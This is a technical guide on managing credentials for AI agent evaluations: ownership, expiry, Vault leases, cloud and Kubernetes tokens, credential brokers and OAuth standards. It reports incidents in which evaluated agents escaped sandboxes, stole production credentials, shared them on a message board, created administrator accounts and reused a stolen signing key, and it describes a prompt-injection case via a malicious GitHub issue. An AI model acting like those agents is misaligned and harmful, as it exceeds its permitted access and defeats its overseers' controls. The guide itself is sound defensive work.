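A credential or data source should be disabled unless a current employee has recently confirmed responsibility for it and can still revoke it. Otherwise, as NIST notes, even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find it and use it to gain more permissions.

Deleting forgotten credentials is risky because some are still needed for important work. For example, an unclaimed token may be needed for the quarterly accounts and have last been used 40 days ago. If the team waits 30 days for complaints and then deletes it, the accounts will fail about three weeks later and nobody will remember why.

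Disabling a credential is safer than deleting it, because an administrator can restore a disabled credential within minutes. The team should check when the credential was last used, announce the date it will stop working, and keep it disabled for longer than the longest routine job, perhaps 100 days for quarterly work. During that time, a named member of the security team should act as temporary owner. Emergency credentials need an exception because they normally go unused for long periods, but each exception still needs an owner.

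The rule can be much stricter for credentials that serve only one evaluation. If an entry has no owner, the harness can block the run, which at worst causes a delay. The slower procedure is for services that other teams also depend on, such as the mirror. If a credential for one of those services has no owner, the team can remove it from the evaluation immediately and take longer to disable it elsewhere.

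Published measurements are of limited help in judging how common the problem is. A vendor's analysis found that cloud identities used just 1 percent of their permissions, but vendors have a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The analysis also measured unused permissions, which an account can have even if its owner is diligent.

A team can measure ownership in its own inventory more directly. Suppose the organisation whose two searches found 36 credentials asks every listed owner to prove that they can revoke the item. Twenty-seven do. Of the rest, four have left, three are team mailboxes that nobody answers, and two lack administrator rights. A quarter of the credentials therefore have no effective owner, even though all of them have a listed one. If the searches also missed four credentials, as the estimate suggested, the true figure is 13 out of 40, or about a third.

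### Dividing responsibility with outside evaluators

When a laboratory hires another company to test its model, no single organisation can revoke all access. The laboratory controls access to the model, and the evaluator usually controls the sandbox and its network. Each may assume the other has checked the boundary between them. The open internet connection in Anthropic's partner environment came from a misunderstanding of this kind.

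Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too.

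Partners are to keep the sandbox offline by default, keep the API keys outside it, and verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. During the evaluation, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and should alert a person and end the run if it goes out of scope. When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope.

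Every prompt should also state the permitted targets and actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants partners to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment. A claim can turn out to be false, as one did in July, and the model then has to guess which other parts of the prompt are wrong.

These practices tell the partner a good deal about how to run the environment. They don't cover who revokes the API key or who keeps the transcripts, so the two organisations need to agree on both in writing. One reasonable division is:

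| Item | Owner | What the other organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Evaluator | Results of a connection test before each evaluation |
| Model API key | Laboratory | A contact who can revoke it at any hour |
| Harness transcripts and network logs | Evaluator | Access, and an agreed storage period |
| Records of calls to the model | Laboratory | Enough detail to match calls to runs |

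The evaluator has to own the network boundary because only its staff can change the configuration. But if the same staff are the only people who verify it, they may repeat any misunderstanding they had when they configured it. A connection test helps because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the set-up. The evaluator starts an idle sandbox, tries to connect from it to an outside address that the evaluator controls, and sends the laboratory the result.

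The laboratory can intervene remotely by revoking the API key. This stops every run that depends on the key, because an agent can't choose its next action without the model. The laboratory should issue a separate key for each evaluation so that revoking one doesn't stop the partner's other work. Programs that an agent has already started may continue after the key is revoked, and only the evaluator can shut those down.

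Transcripts are a data source that needs an owner, because they may contain any password that an agent printed on the screen and are the only practical way to find out later which runs had access to something they shouldn't have. Anthropic says that before the incidents it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. An owner with a complete list of runs could at least have noticed that some transcripts were missing from the company's first search for runs with internet access.

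### NIST's work on agent identity

No US standard yet sets out how organisations should give agents identities and owners. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST proposed a project to work this out at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example solutions with commercially available technology. The project would produce a practical guide based on systems built in the centre's laboratories.

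Booth and colleagues propose five areas of work:

- telling agents apart from people, so that access systems can manage each appropriately
- deciding what an agent may do, using standards such as OAuth 2.0, which governs how one program receives limited access to another
- linking an agent to the user who delegated authority to it
- linking logged actions to the agent that took them
- tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from.

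Much of the paper consists of questions, and several apply directly to evaluations: whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. One identity per run is a possible answer to the first question, but the paper doesn't recommend either option.

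The proposed project fits evaluations only partly. Its suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development inside an organisation, and it leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. It also focuses considerably on agents that act on behalf of a user. No user has asked for anything in the coding evaluation, so Tom would have to stand in as the person each run's actions are traced to.

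The comment period closed on 2 April. According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans to go ahead with a demonstration project. Some respondents have a commercial interest in the outcome, including SpruceID, which builds digital identity systems and submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026).

NIST has since published its material as a series. The August post on familiar mistakes came first, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) came second, in October. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". In mid-November the page had a summary of the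 comments and an online resource hub, but no later draft of the paper, and the centre was still accepting feedback on a rolling basis.

The technical standards for identifying agents are also unsettled. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that groups working on OAuth, workload identity and tracing delegated actions all discussed the topic at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. An evaluation team that builds its own system may later have to change the format of its identities, but Amina, Jonas, Mei and Luis will still need to answer their alerts.

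## Making credentials expire by themselves

An owner can revoke a credential only after noticing a problem or remembering that the credential exists, but expiry requires neither. A credential's lifetime is the time from when it is issued to when it automatically stops working. Revoking a credential disables it before its lifetime ends, and rotating it replaces it with a new one and disables the old one.

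### How long leaked credentials keep working

Leaked credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes repeated tests of secrets that the company had found and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and about 64 percent in January 2026. At that rate, the number still working would take almost eight years to halve.

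GitGuardian also counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. It says teams leave old secrets in place because replacing them could cause an outage. The company sells secret-scanning software, so it benefits from concern about leaks. Its figures exclude most passwords and private keys, which a scanner can't test. Still, trying the same credentials again a year later is a fairly direct way to measure whether they still work.

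An expiry date helps only if nobody extends it. In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on GitHub to image-recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed token that grants access to files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token gave full control of an entire storage account, including permission to delete files. It was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it to 2051.

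Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft invalidated the token two days later. The account contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers that held passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link had worked for almost three years, but would have expired in less than 15 months if its original expiry date had been kept.

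Microsoft (2023) concluded that the leak exposed no customer data. Its scanner had detected the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. The token in the link would also have been hard to inventory, because Azure keeps no record of tokens of this type. The user's browser signs the token with the storage account's key, and an administrator can revoke it only by replacing that key, which also disables every other token signed with it. Microsoft recommends a lifetime of one hour or less for such links.

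### An expiry time inside a signed token

Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, set out a widely used format for signed tokens. Expiry works as follows:

1. The issuer writes a short text that names the holder and the service that should accept the token, and gives an issue time and an expiry time.
2. The issuer signs the text with its signing key.
3. The service checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the expiry time, the signature no longer matches.
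4. The service compares the expiry time with its own clock and rejects the token if that time has come.

A sample token in Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* expires one hour after it is issued. Services may accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, in case their clocks disagree. The expiry field is optional, according to the standard's wording in Vapor's *ExpirationClaim*, and a signed token without one may work indefinitely. A team should therefore decode each token and record any expiry time it finds.

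A service can do all of this without contacting the issuer. These offline checks are fast and keep working when the issuer is down, but they can't detect that an owner has revoked a token. To reject revoked tokens before they expire, the service has to check each token with the issuer or receive a list of revoked ones. Otherwise the only remedy is to stop accepting the signing key, which invalidates every token signed with it.

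### Shorter lifetimes for web certificates

Web browsers face the same problem with the certificates that prove a website's identity. A browser can check a certificate's dates on its own, but it typically has to rely on a separate service to learn whether the certificate has been revoked. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Twenty-five issuers voted in favour and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour.

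The maximum validity of a TLS certificate falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* confirms that the 200-day limit took effect on schedule.

The Forum argues that revocation is unreliable because several parties have to act before it works. Issuers don't always revoke a certificate in time, even when the rules set a deadline, and browsers may give up on a status check that takes too long. The Forum calls validity periods, by contrast, "incredibly reliable". It also argues that a certificate is accurate when issued and becomes less so with age, for example when a domain changes hands.

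These rules apply only to certificates for public websites, and 47 days would be far too long for a credential that an agent needs for an afternoon. But the argument about revocation applies equally to an evaluation's internal services, which can check a clock more reliably than they can receive notice of every revocation.

### Leases in a secret store

Some services, such as databases, use passwords that contain no expiry time. A secret store can add one by creating a separate credential for each request and deleting it later. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store, does this with leases. A lease is a record of how long a credential should last and whether the holder may renew it. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* describes the process:

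1. A program, such as the harness, asks Vault for a credential.
2. Vault creates one on the target service and returns it with a lease ID and a duration.
3. The program renews the lease before it runs out, if the lease allows this.
4. When the lease expires or someone revokes it, Vault disables the credential. For AWS, it deletes the access keys.

Vault counts a renewal from the time of the request, not from the end of the current lease. If a program requests an hour when 20 minutes remain, the lease will have 60 minutes left, not 80. Vault can also grant less time than requested, so the program has to check the reply for the actual duration. An administrator can set a maximum lifetime that renewals cannot extend.

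Leases are easy to revoke in groups. Each lease ID begins with the path from which the program requested the credential, so if an evaluation has its own path, one command can revoke all its credentials. Revoking a Vault token also revokes every lease created with it. If the harness uses a different Vault token for each run, an owner can stop one run's access without affecting the others.

Teams can easily forget to shorten Vault's default lifetime, which is 32 days according to HashiCorp's *Tune the lease time-to-live (TTL)*, much longer than most runs. They can also easily overlook that Vault's key-value store, where they keep existing passwords and keys, issues no leases. Moving the issue tracker's password there stores it more safely, but the password will still never expire.

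A lease also works only if the secret store can delete the credential when the lease ends. If the store is down or can't connect to the database, the password may keep working. Deckhouse's *Lease, renewal, and revoke*, the documentation for a similar product, includes a command for counting leases that the store tried and failed to revoke. If the target service can set an expiry date on an account, the team should use that too.

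### Temporary cloud credentials

A program that takes on a cloud role receives temporary credentials. At AWS, these last one hour by default. They can be set to last as little as 15 minutes, or up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it. Some other kinds of temporary credentials last 12 hours by default and can last up to 36.

An administrator can take away all the permissions of temporary AWS credentials before they expire, because AWS checks a caller's permissions at every request. The credentials still prove who the caller is until they expire. This is why AWS's documentation seems to disagree about whether they can be revoked. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that they "cannot be revoked", while *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to revoke them.

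The standard method adds a rule that denies all access by sessions of the role that began before a given moment. The rule affects every current session, so in the coding evaluation it would stop all the active runs. It doesn't affect sessions that begin more than about 30 seconds after the administrator applies it, so an agent that can take on the role again could regain access in less than a minute. The administrator has to remove that ability too.

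An administrator can also deny a single session. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that a session's name can change when one role takes on another, but its "source identity" stays fixed once set. The harness should therefore put the run's number in the source identity. The rule that blocks a session should deny access explicitly, because a bucket's own policy can still admit the caller after the role has lost its permissions. Changes may take a few minutes to take effect.

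### Cluster tokens that end with their container

The token that Kubernetes places in each pod lasts one hour by default, and a Kubernetes component on the machine replaces it before it expires. Deleting the pod invalidates its token early, and Kubernetes has no other specific way to do this.

A default Kubernetes setting can extend a token's lifetime to as much as a year, though the deployment file may still show about an hour. According to Kubernetes' *kube apiserver*, the reference for version 1.35, the extension prevents failures in programs written for older tokens and overrides any maximum the administrator has set. An audit rule from the security company Tenable recommends turning the extension off because a stolen token could otherwise remain valid for a long time.

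The extension matters most when an interrupted clean-up leaves a pod running. It can also matter if another service checks cluster tokens offline, because an offline check can't detect that the pod has gone. The default token lists the cluster's own control interface as its intended recipient, so other services should reject it, but a service that didn't check the recipient could accept a copy for up to a year. Services can use TokenReview, an online check in Kubernetes, to verify that a token's pod still exists.

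| Credential | Can an owner end it early? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token, checked offline | Only by withdrawing the signing key | Every other token from that key stops too |
| Vault lease | Yes, singly or by path | Vault can't connect to the service |
| Temporary AWS credentials | Yes, by denying their permissions | The agent takes on the role again |
| Cluster token | Yes, by deleting the pod | Another service checks the token offline |
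| Password or API key without a lease | Yes, by disabling it | Nobody remembers to do it |

### Calculating the exposure

A team can compare lifetimes by asking how long a thief could use a stolen copy. Suppose a run lasts R hours and uses a credential issued at the start with a lifetime of L hours, where L is at least R. If the credential leaks t hours into the run, it will work for another L − t hours. When every moment of the run is equally likely, the average value of t is R/2, so

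expected usable time = L − R/2

For a 6-hour run, a one-year token leaves 8,760 − 3 = 8,757 hours on average, and a 12-hour token leaves 9.

If the harness instead replaces a one-hour token every hour, a leak happens at a random point in the current token's hour, so someone who has only a copy of the token can use it for 30 minutes on average. In practice, the harness has to renew a little early. If it replaces a one-hour token every 45 minutes, the average rises to 60 − 45/2 = 37.5 minutes, because the old token keeps working for 15 minutes after its replacement arrives.

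Credential lifetime matters even if a team revokes every credential when a run ends, because revocation can fail. If revocation always worked, any credential issued for the run would have an average exposure of R/2, or 3 hours, but if it fails in a fraction f of runs, the average becomes R/2 + f(L − R). The right-hand column below assumes that f is 1 percent.

| Credential in a 6-hour run | Expiry only | Expiry and revocation at the end |
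|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,757 hours | 91 hours |
| 32 days, Vault's default | 765 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 hours | 9 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 hour, replaced hourly | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes, replaced every 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Revocation works 99 times out of 100, but the rare failures still largely determine the result for the one-year token, while they hardly affect it for a 12-hour token.

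Sharing a credential between runs also means that a leaked one stays usable for longer. If 20 of the coding evaluation's 200 runs are active at a time and each lasts 6 hours, the whole evaluation takes 60 hours, and a shared token has to last that long. If the token leaks at a random time, it stays valid for another 30 hours on average, compared with 3 hours if each run has its own 6-hour token.

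The assumption of a random moment is probably too optimistic, because an agent can read its environment variables with its first command, when nearly all of the credential's lifetime remains. For planning, the team should treat L as the worst case and L − R/2 as the average.

### Lifetimes compared with agent speed

Agents can do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents obtained production credentials from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38, and the credentials were on the agents' shared message board by 05:04. If those credentials had been one-hour tokens stolen at a random point in their lifetime, each would have had a 57 percent chance (34/60) of still working 26 minutes later.

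OpenAI's timeline makes it possible to measure several other intervals between an agent obtaining access and a later event.

| What agents obtained | What happened next | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator token for the mirror | They created an administrator account | 13 minutes |
| Hugging Face production credentials | They posted them on the message board | 26 minutes |
| The mirror's signing key | They surveyed the mirror's administrator functions | 30 minutes |
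| Leaked credentials for "Organization 1" | They uploaded a file to the account | 45 minutes |
| Key to Hugging Face's private network | They connected an outside machine to the network | 26 hours 41 minutes |

A fresh one-hour credential would have outlasted every interval except the last. A 15-minute credential would have expired during every interval except the first. This comparison doesn't really apply to the signing key, because agents could use it to make new tokens. The table may overstate how much time agents need. They could have used a credential before the event in the timeline, and an agent that noticed that a credential was short-lived might work faster.

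A short lifetime also can't undo what someone does while a credential is valid, such as creating an administrator account, deleting files or copying a database.

Human responders are unlikely to stop concerning activity before a one-hour token expires. OpenAI's new goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces such activity. If responders can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity, so the process could take about an hour even when it works as planned. On 19 July, before these changes, responders began stopping runs more than five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert.

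Short lifetimes protect more against later use of a credential than against the agent that first obtains it. They limit what a later run can do with a token left on a message board, and what a stranger can do with one in an old log. To limit what the first agent can do in the few minutes before the credential expires, the team has to narrow the credential's permissions or keep the credential out of the sandbox.

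### Signing keys and the right to renew

Expiry offers no protection against someone who holds a signing key, because they can make new tokens and choose when each one expires. OpenAI observed that when agents reused the mirror's stolen signing key in July, they did not need to maintain a hidden foothold there because they could generate new administrator credentials whenever they wanted.

Being able to renew a token has a similar effect. Many login systems issue a short-lived token for everyday use and a longer-lived refresh token, which the holder can exchange for new short-lived ones. On 26 June, an agent used the mirror's shared credential to obtain a legitimate refresh token. If a sandbox contains a one-hour token and a 30-day refresh token, the team should use 30 days in the exposure calculation. For a 6-hour run, the result is then 717 hours instead of half an hour.

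Some systems renew credentials without a refresh token that a scanner could find. Kubernetes writes each new cluster token to the same file inside the pod, so an agent there can always read a current one. An agent can also keep requesting temporary credentials from a cloud machine's metadata address. In both cases, the short lifetime limits how long a copied credential works elsewhere, but an agent in the sandbox has access for the whole run.

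A service can also give a new token to anyone who asks, as OpenAI's mirror did when it issued one-year tokens to anonymous callers. The inventory should record how each credential gets replaced and what a caller needs to replace it. A credential's effective expiry is the latest date to which it could be extended using anything the run can reach.

Signing keys need rotation too, which means retiring the old key as well as creating a new one. Kubernetes can accept tokens signed with several keys at once, so tokens from the old key keep working during a planned change. If a key is stolen, the team has to remove it from the accepted list immediately, which invalidates every token signed with it. This causes little disruption when runs already replace their tokens every hour, because the harness can issue new ones early, but if many programs depend on one-year tokens, it could cause an outage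 that discourages teams from rotating anything.

### Runs that outlast their tokens

The main practical objection to short lifetimes is that an agent may work for many hours, and an expired token could ruin the run. A longer token isn't always available. AWS's *API Operations* says a session is limited to one hour when one role takes on another. A harness that uses its own role to take on a separate one for each run must therefore renew its credentials during a 6-hour run.

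The harness can renew the token from outside the sandbox, where it keeps the right to renew. It requests a new token before the old one expires and writes it into the sandbox. AWS notes that some of its libraries can refresh credentials automatically. This is convenient in the harness, but a library inside the sandbox can do it only if the right to renew is also in the sandbox. The team can also use a credential broker, which keeps the token itself outside the sandbox.

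Renewal needs a hard maximum, or a faulty harness could keep renewing a forgotten run's access for weeks. For a run with a 6-hour time limit, a 7-hour maximum leaves time for a slow start and clean-up. The service or secret store has to enforce the maximum, because a limit in the harness's code would fail along with the harness. Any extension should need the owner's approval and a new end date, so that nobody can move an expiry date from 2021 to 2051 without a second person seeing it.

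If renewal fails, the harness should pause the agent and retry the renewal, and shut the run down if the token is about to expire. Letting the agent continue without access, so that its package downloads suddenly fail, for example, could give it a reason to look for another credential. OpenAI found that its models' probing during training was particularly common when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

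Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)*, the documentation for an older version of a Vault client, describes a similar pattern for ordinary applications. The client renews each lease just before it expires, up to the final limit, and revokes its leases when the application shuts down. The documentation advises against turning this off, partly because credentials would then remain valid after shutdown.

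Short token lifetimes cause some runs to fail. With one-hour tokens replaced hourly, each 6-hour run needs five renewals, so 200 runs need 1,000. If one renewal in a thousand fails permanently, the team should expect to lose about one run. With 15-minute tokens, 200 runs need 4,600 renewals, and the expected loss rises to between four and five runs. Renewing early reduces these losses because the harness has more time to retry.

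Longer runs need more credential renewals, so a failed renewal is more likely to interrupt them. If hard tasks take longer and the team discards interrupted runs, the results will contain too few attempts at hard tasks and make the agent look better than it is. The team should repeat the interrupted runs instead.

An outage of the secret store wastes more time. If it lasts longer than the tokens do, all 20 active runs stop, which wastes about 60 hours of agent time at an average of 3 hours per run. This is a good reason to run the store on more than one machine, but not to issue one-year tokens.

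### Lifetimes for the coding evaluation

No entry in the coding evaluation's inventory has an end date, except the cluster token that the team has since turned off. The team can now set an end date for each of the others, based on how long a run lasts (6 hours) and how long the evaluation lasts (60 hours).

| Entry | New lifetime | Who renews it | What ends access if the harness crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
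| Model API key | 72 hours | Nobody | A scheduled job outside the harness deletes the key |
| Mirror token | 1 hour, up to 7 hours in total | Harness, every 45 minutes | The mirror rejects the expired token |
| Tracker password | 7 hours | Nobody | The secret store ends the lease and disables the account |
| Bucket of task files | 7 hours | Nobody | The signed link to the files expires |

The last column matters most, because a crashed harness can't revoke credentials. If the provider doesn't let customers set an expiry date for the API key, a scheduled job has to revoke it. The tracker password needs a secret store that can create and disable tracker accounts. If the store can't do that, another scheduled job has to change the password.

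The bucket allows anonymous access, so it has no credential that could expire. Luis, its owner, has to close that access and give each run a signed link. The link should be read-only and open only that run's task files. If it covers the whole storage account, as Microsoft's did, an agent still has plenty of time to copy or delete everything before the link expires after 7 hours.

Automated checks can find credentials that never expire, but they may not measure how long other credentials last. LatticeFlow's *Credential Hygiene (Claude Managed Agent)*, a vendor's check for agent deployments, flags fixed bearer tokens and passes tokens issued through OAuth. Because it classifies tokens by type, an OAuth token that lasts a month could pass. The team can test whether the mirror token expires by saving a copy and trying to download a package with it after its expiry time. If the mirror's 30-minute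 login cache ignores the expiry time, a one-hour token may work for up to 90 minutes, and the inventory should list its lifetime as 90 minutes.

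## Giving a run access without giving it the credential

Even a one-hour token works for anyone who copies it before it expires. A team can prevent this by keeping the credential out of the sandbox. Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked for cyber evaluations to run by default in a sandbox that can connect only to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside. An agent program inside the sandbox can still call the model if a service outside adds the key to each request.

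An agent can't copy, print or pass on a credential it never holds. If a run posts everything in its environment on the issue tracker, later runs won't find the credential there. The owner also has only one copy to change when replacing the credential.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices, requires that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials, but allows the program around the model to hold them. This separation is hard to maintain in an evaluation because the model's commands can often read the files and environment variables in the sandbox. The team therefore has to keep the credentials out of the sandbox as well as the prompt.

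### How a broker handles a request

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built a prototype that includes most of these steps:

1. A program in the sandbox sends the broker a request with no credential in it.
2. The broker identifies the run.
3. It checks the method (such as reading or posting), the destination and the content against a list of what this run may do.
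4. It checks whether the run has any of its quota left.
5. It adds the credential and forwards the request to the service.
6. It strips any secrets from the reply, returns the rest to the sandbox and records what happened.

In step 2, the broker shouldn't rely on what the agent says about itself. In the prototype, the operating system identifies the connecting process for the broker. An evaluation team could instead give each sandbox its own private connection to the broker. Each request in the prototype also carries a sequence number, a random value and a timestamp, so a copy of an earlier request won't work.

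*Agent Authenticator* similarly takes the destination from the program that opens the network connection, so the model can't name one service and have the credential used at another.

The content check in step 3 matters even when the sandbox can reach only the model's API, because a program in the sandbox could send a request that turns on the provider's own web search or code execution. Jin and colleagues' prototype compares the body of each request with a description of the permitted format, and the team can leave these tools out of that description.

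Step 6 is harder than it looks because a service may repeat the credential in an error message, possibly encoded so that a simple text search would miss it. It is safer for the broker to return only the fields the agent needs.

Some products called "brokers" work differently. elizaOS's *Scenario Matrix*, a guide to test accounts for an agent framework, describes a "CredentialBroker" that supplies credentials as environment variables. This may be convenient for organising test accounts, but a program that can read those variables can copy the credentials. The inventory should record where each credential is during a run, whatever the product is called.

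*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare agents that replaced credentials an audit had found in shell settings, workspace files and configuration files that any user could read. The broker runs in a second container beside the agent's, and the two share a local network connection. On Kubernetes, network rules usually apply to a whole pod, so a rule that lets the broker connect to a service would also let an agent in the same pod connect to it, though without the key. An evaluation team should therefore put the broker in a separate pod.

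### The issue tracker through a broker

Suppose run 57 of the coding evaluation has to fix the fault described in bug report 312. Amina moves the test user's password from the sandbox to a broker and, with Mei's agreement, allows the run two operations.

| Request from run 57 | Rule | What the broker does |
|---|---|---|
| Read bug report 312 | Allowed up to 20 times | Logs in as the test user and returns the description and comments |
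| Comment on bug report 312 | Allowed up to 3 times, 4,000 characters each | Posts the comment as the test user |
| Read bug report 88 | Not on the list | Refuses without contacting the tracker |

Bug report 88 is old and includes a pasted log with a password in it. The tracker would have let the test user read it, because the tracker's own permissions cover all bug reports. The broker can impose a narrower limit than the service offers. The elizaOS guide describes a comparable check for text messages, in which the software refuses any phone number except the test recipient's before it contacts the phone company.

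The rules also cut the number of links between runs on the tracker from 39,800 to 800. Only the five runs that attempt the same task now share a bug report, which leaves 5 × 4 = 20 links for each of the 40 tasks.

All 200 runs can keep using one tracker account, because the broker's log shows which run made each request. Amina can stop run 57 by deleting its two rules, without changing the password or interrupting the other runs. If a fault affects every run, the quota limits the damage to 600 comments in total.

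### When a token has to enter the sandbox

A broker doesn't suit every connection, because it has to be able to interpret the requests it checks, and large downloads can overload it. The draft specification *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the agent holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No service credential | All traffic passes through the broker |
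| Minted token | A narrow token that expires within minutes | The agent can copy it while it works |
| Wrapped credential | The real long-lived credential, which the broker revokes afterwards | It keeps working if revocation fails |

Hartman recommends minted tokens wherever a service supports them, and wrapped credentials only for old services with no alternative. Minted tokens make sense for an office agent that calls many cloud services. An evaluation uses only a few services, and the agent has more reason to probe them, so a proxy is the better default.

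Proxies also work with services that accept only a fixed key. This is a considerable advantage because most narrow tokens rely on OAuth, a family of standards that few MCP servers seem to use. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis in which only 8.5 percent of the open-source servers used it.

If a token must enter the sandbox, the team should first limit its scope, which is the set of actions it permits, and its audience, which is the set of services that should accept it. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a way for a program to name the service it wants a token for, so that the issuer can restrict the token to that service. If the tracker leaks a token restricted to the tracker, the mirror will reject it. Campbell's 2019 draft of the standard treats both limits as necessary for the safe use of bearer tokens.

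If the harness has only a broad token, it can exchange it for a narrower one, as *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes. Suppose the broad token allows reading and writing at both the mirror and the tracker. The harness sends it to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and asks for permission to read at the mirror. The server checks the request and returns a new token that allows only that. An agent that steals the new token can't publish packages or access the tracker.

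The exchange has three traps:

- The broad token remains valid afterwards, so the exchange has to happen outside the sandbox.
- The server should require the harness to prove its own identity, or anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.
- A request that names several services and several actions asks for every combination. If the harness needs to read at the mirror and write at the tracker, and asks for both at once, it may receive four permissions, including permission to write to the mirror. It should make a separate request for each service.

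The last kind of limit binds a token to a private key, so that a stolen copy of the token is useless on its own. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies that the issuer ties the token to a public key and that the program using the token signs a fresh proof for every request with the matching private key. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.

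DPoP protects much less against an agent that can use the key where it is stored. Fett and colleagues describe this problem for malicious code in a web page and treat it as outside DPoP's scope. Such code can also sign proofs in advance, with future times, and send them elsewhere with the token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value issued by the service. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so it doesn't limit what an agent writes in a comment.

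Fett and colleagues consider binding more robust than audience limits, which many organisations have found too cumbersome. The coding evaluation has only four services, so it can probably use both.

### Tokens that name the agent and the person behind it

A token can also record who is acting for whom. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, in which a service can't tell the agent from the person it represents, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation, with both identities in the token. In the coding evaluation, the token would name both Tom and run 57, so the mirror could block the run without blocking Tom.

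Delegation is more complicated when an agent hands work to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth was not designed to handle such chains efficiently. In *Agent Authenticator*, an agent can delegate access only if its own grant allows it. It can pass on only a subset of its own services and actions, and the new grant can't expire later than its own.

Tools create chains as well. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a tool should not forward the token it received from an agent, because any service along the way could then steal it. They recommend that the tool exchange it for a token suited to the next service. Within a group of connected services, they suggest a transaction token, which works only for one transaction with fixed details. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding a field to this token that identifies the acting agent. *Credential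 Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) combines existing mechanisms to keep the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents and to ensure that revoking access also revokes it further down the chain.

Token exchange, resource indicators and DPoP are published standards. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and had replaced it with its own version by September 2026. Hartman's, Raut's and Sweeney's proposals are individual drafts, which lapse after six months unless someone renews them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent software still lacks standard practices for handling secrets.

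### Stealing a credential and misusing access

A broker stops an agent from stealing a credential, but the agent can still misuse the access the broker provides. If the agent in run 57 writes abuse or a stranger's password in a comment on bug report 312, the broker will post the comment, because commenting there is allowed.

*AI Identity* (2026) explains that a service using OAuth can confirm that a token is valid and has the right scope, but this doesn't prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone induces a program with legitimate authority to use it against the wrong target. *Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 case in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository that its user could open. Moving the token to a broker with equally broad rules would not have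 prevented this, but a rule limiting access to the public repository would have blocked the reads.

Jin and colleagues' experiments show that the evidence on theft differs from the evidence on misuse. They used prompts designed to make the agent reveal the secret, and compared their broker with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly.

| Outcome | Two systems with direct secrets | Broker |
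|---|---|---|
| Agent revealed a web API key | Every trial | No trial |
| Agent revealed an SSH key, used for logging in to remote machines | No trial | No trial |
| Agent used a credential outside its permitted scope | No trial | No trial |
| Agent completed a legitimate request | Every trial | Every trial |

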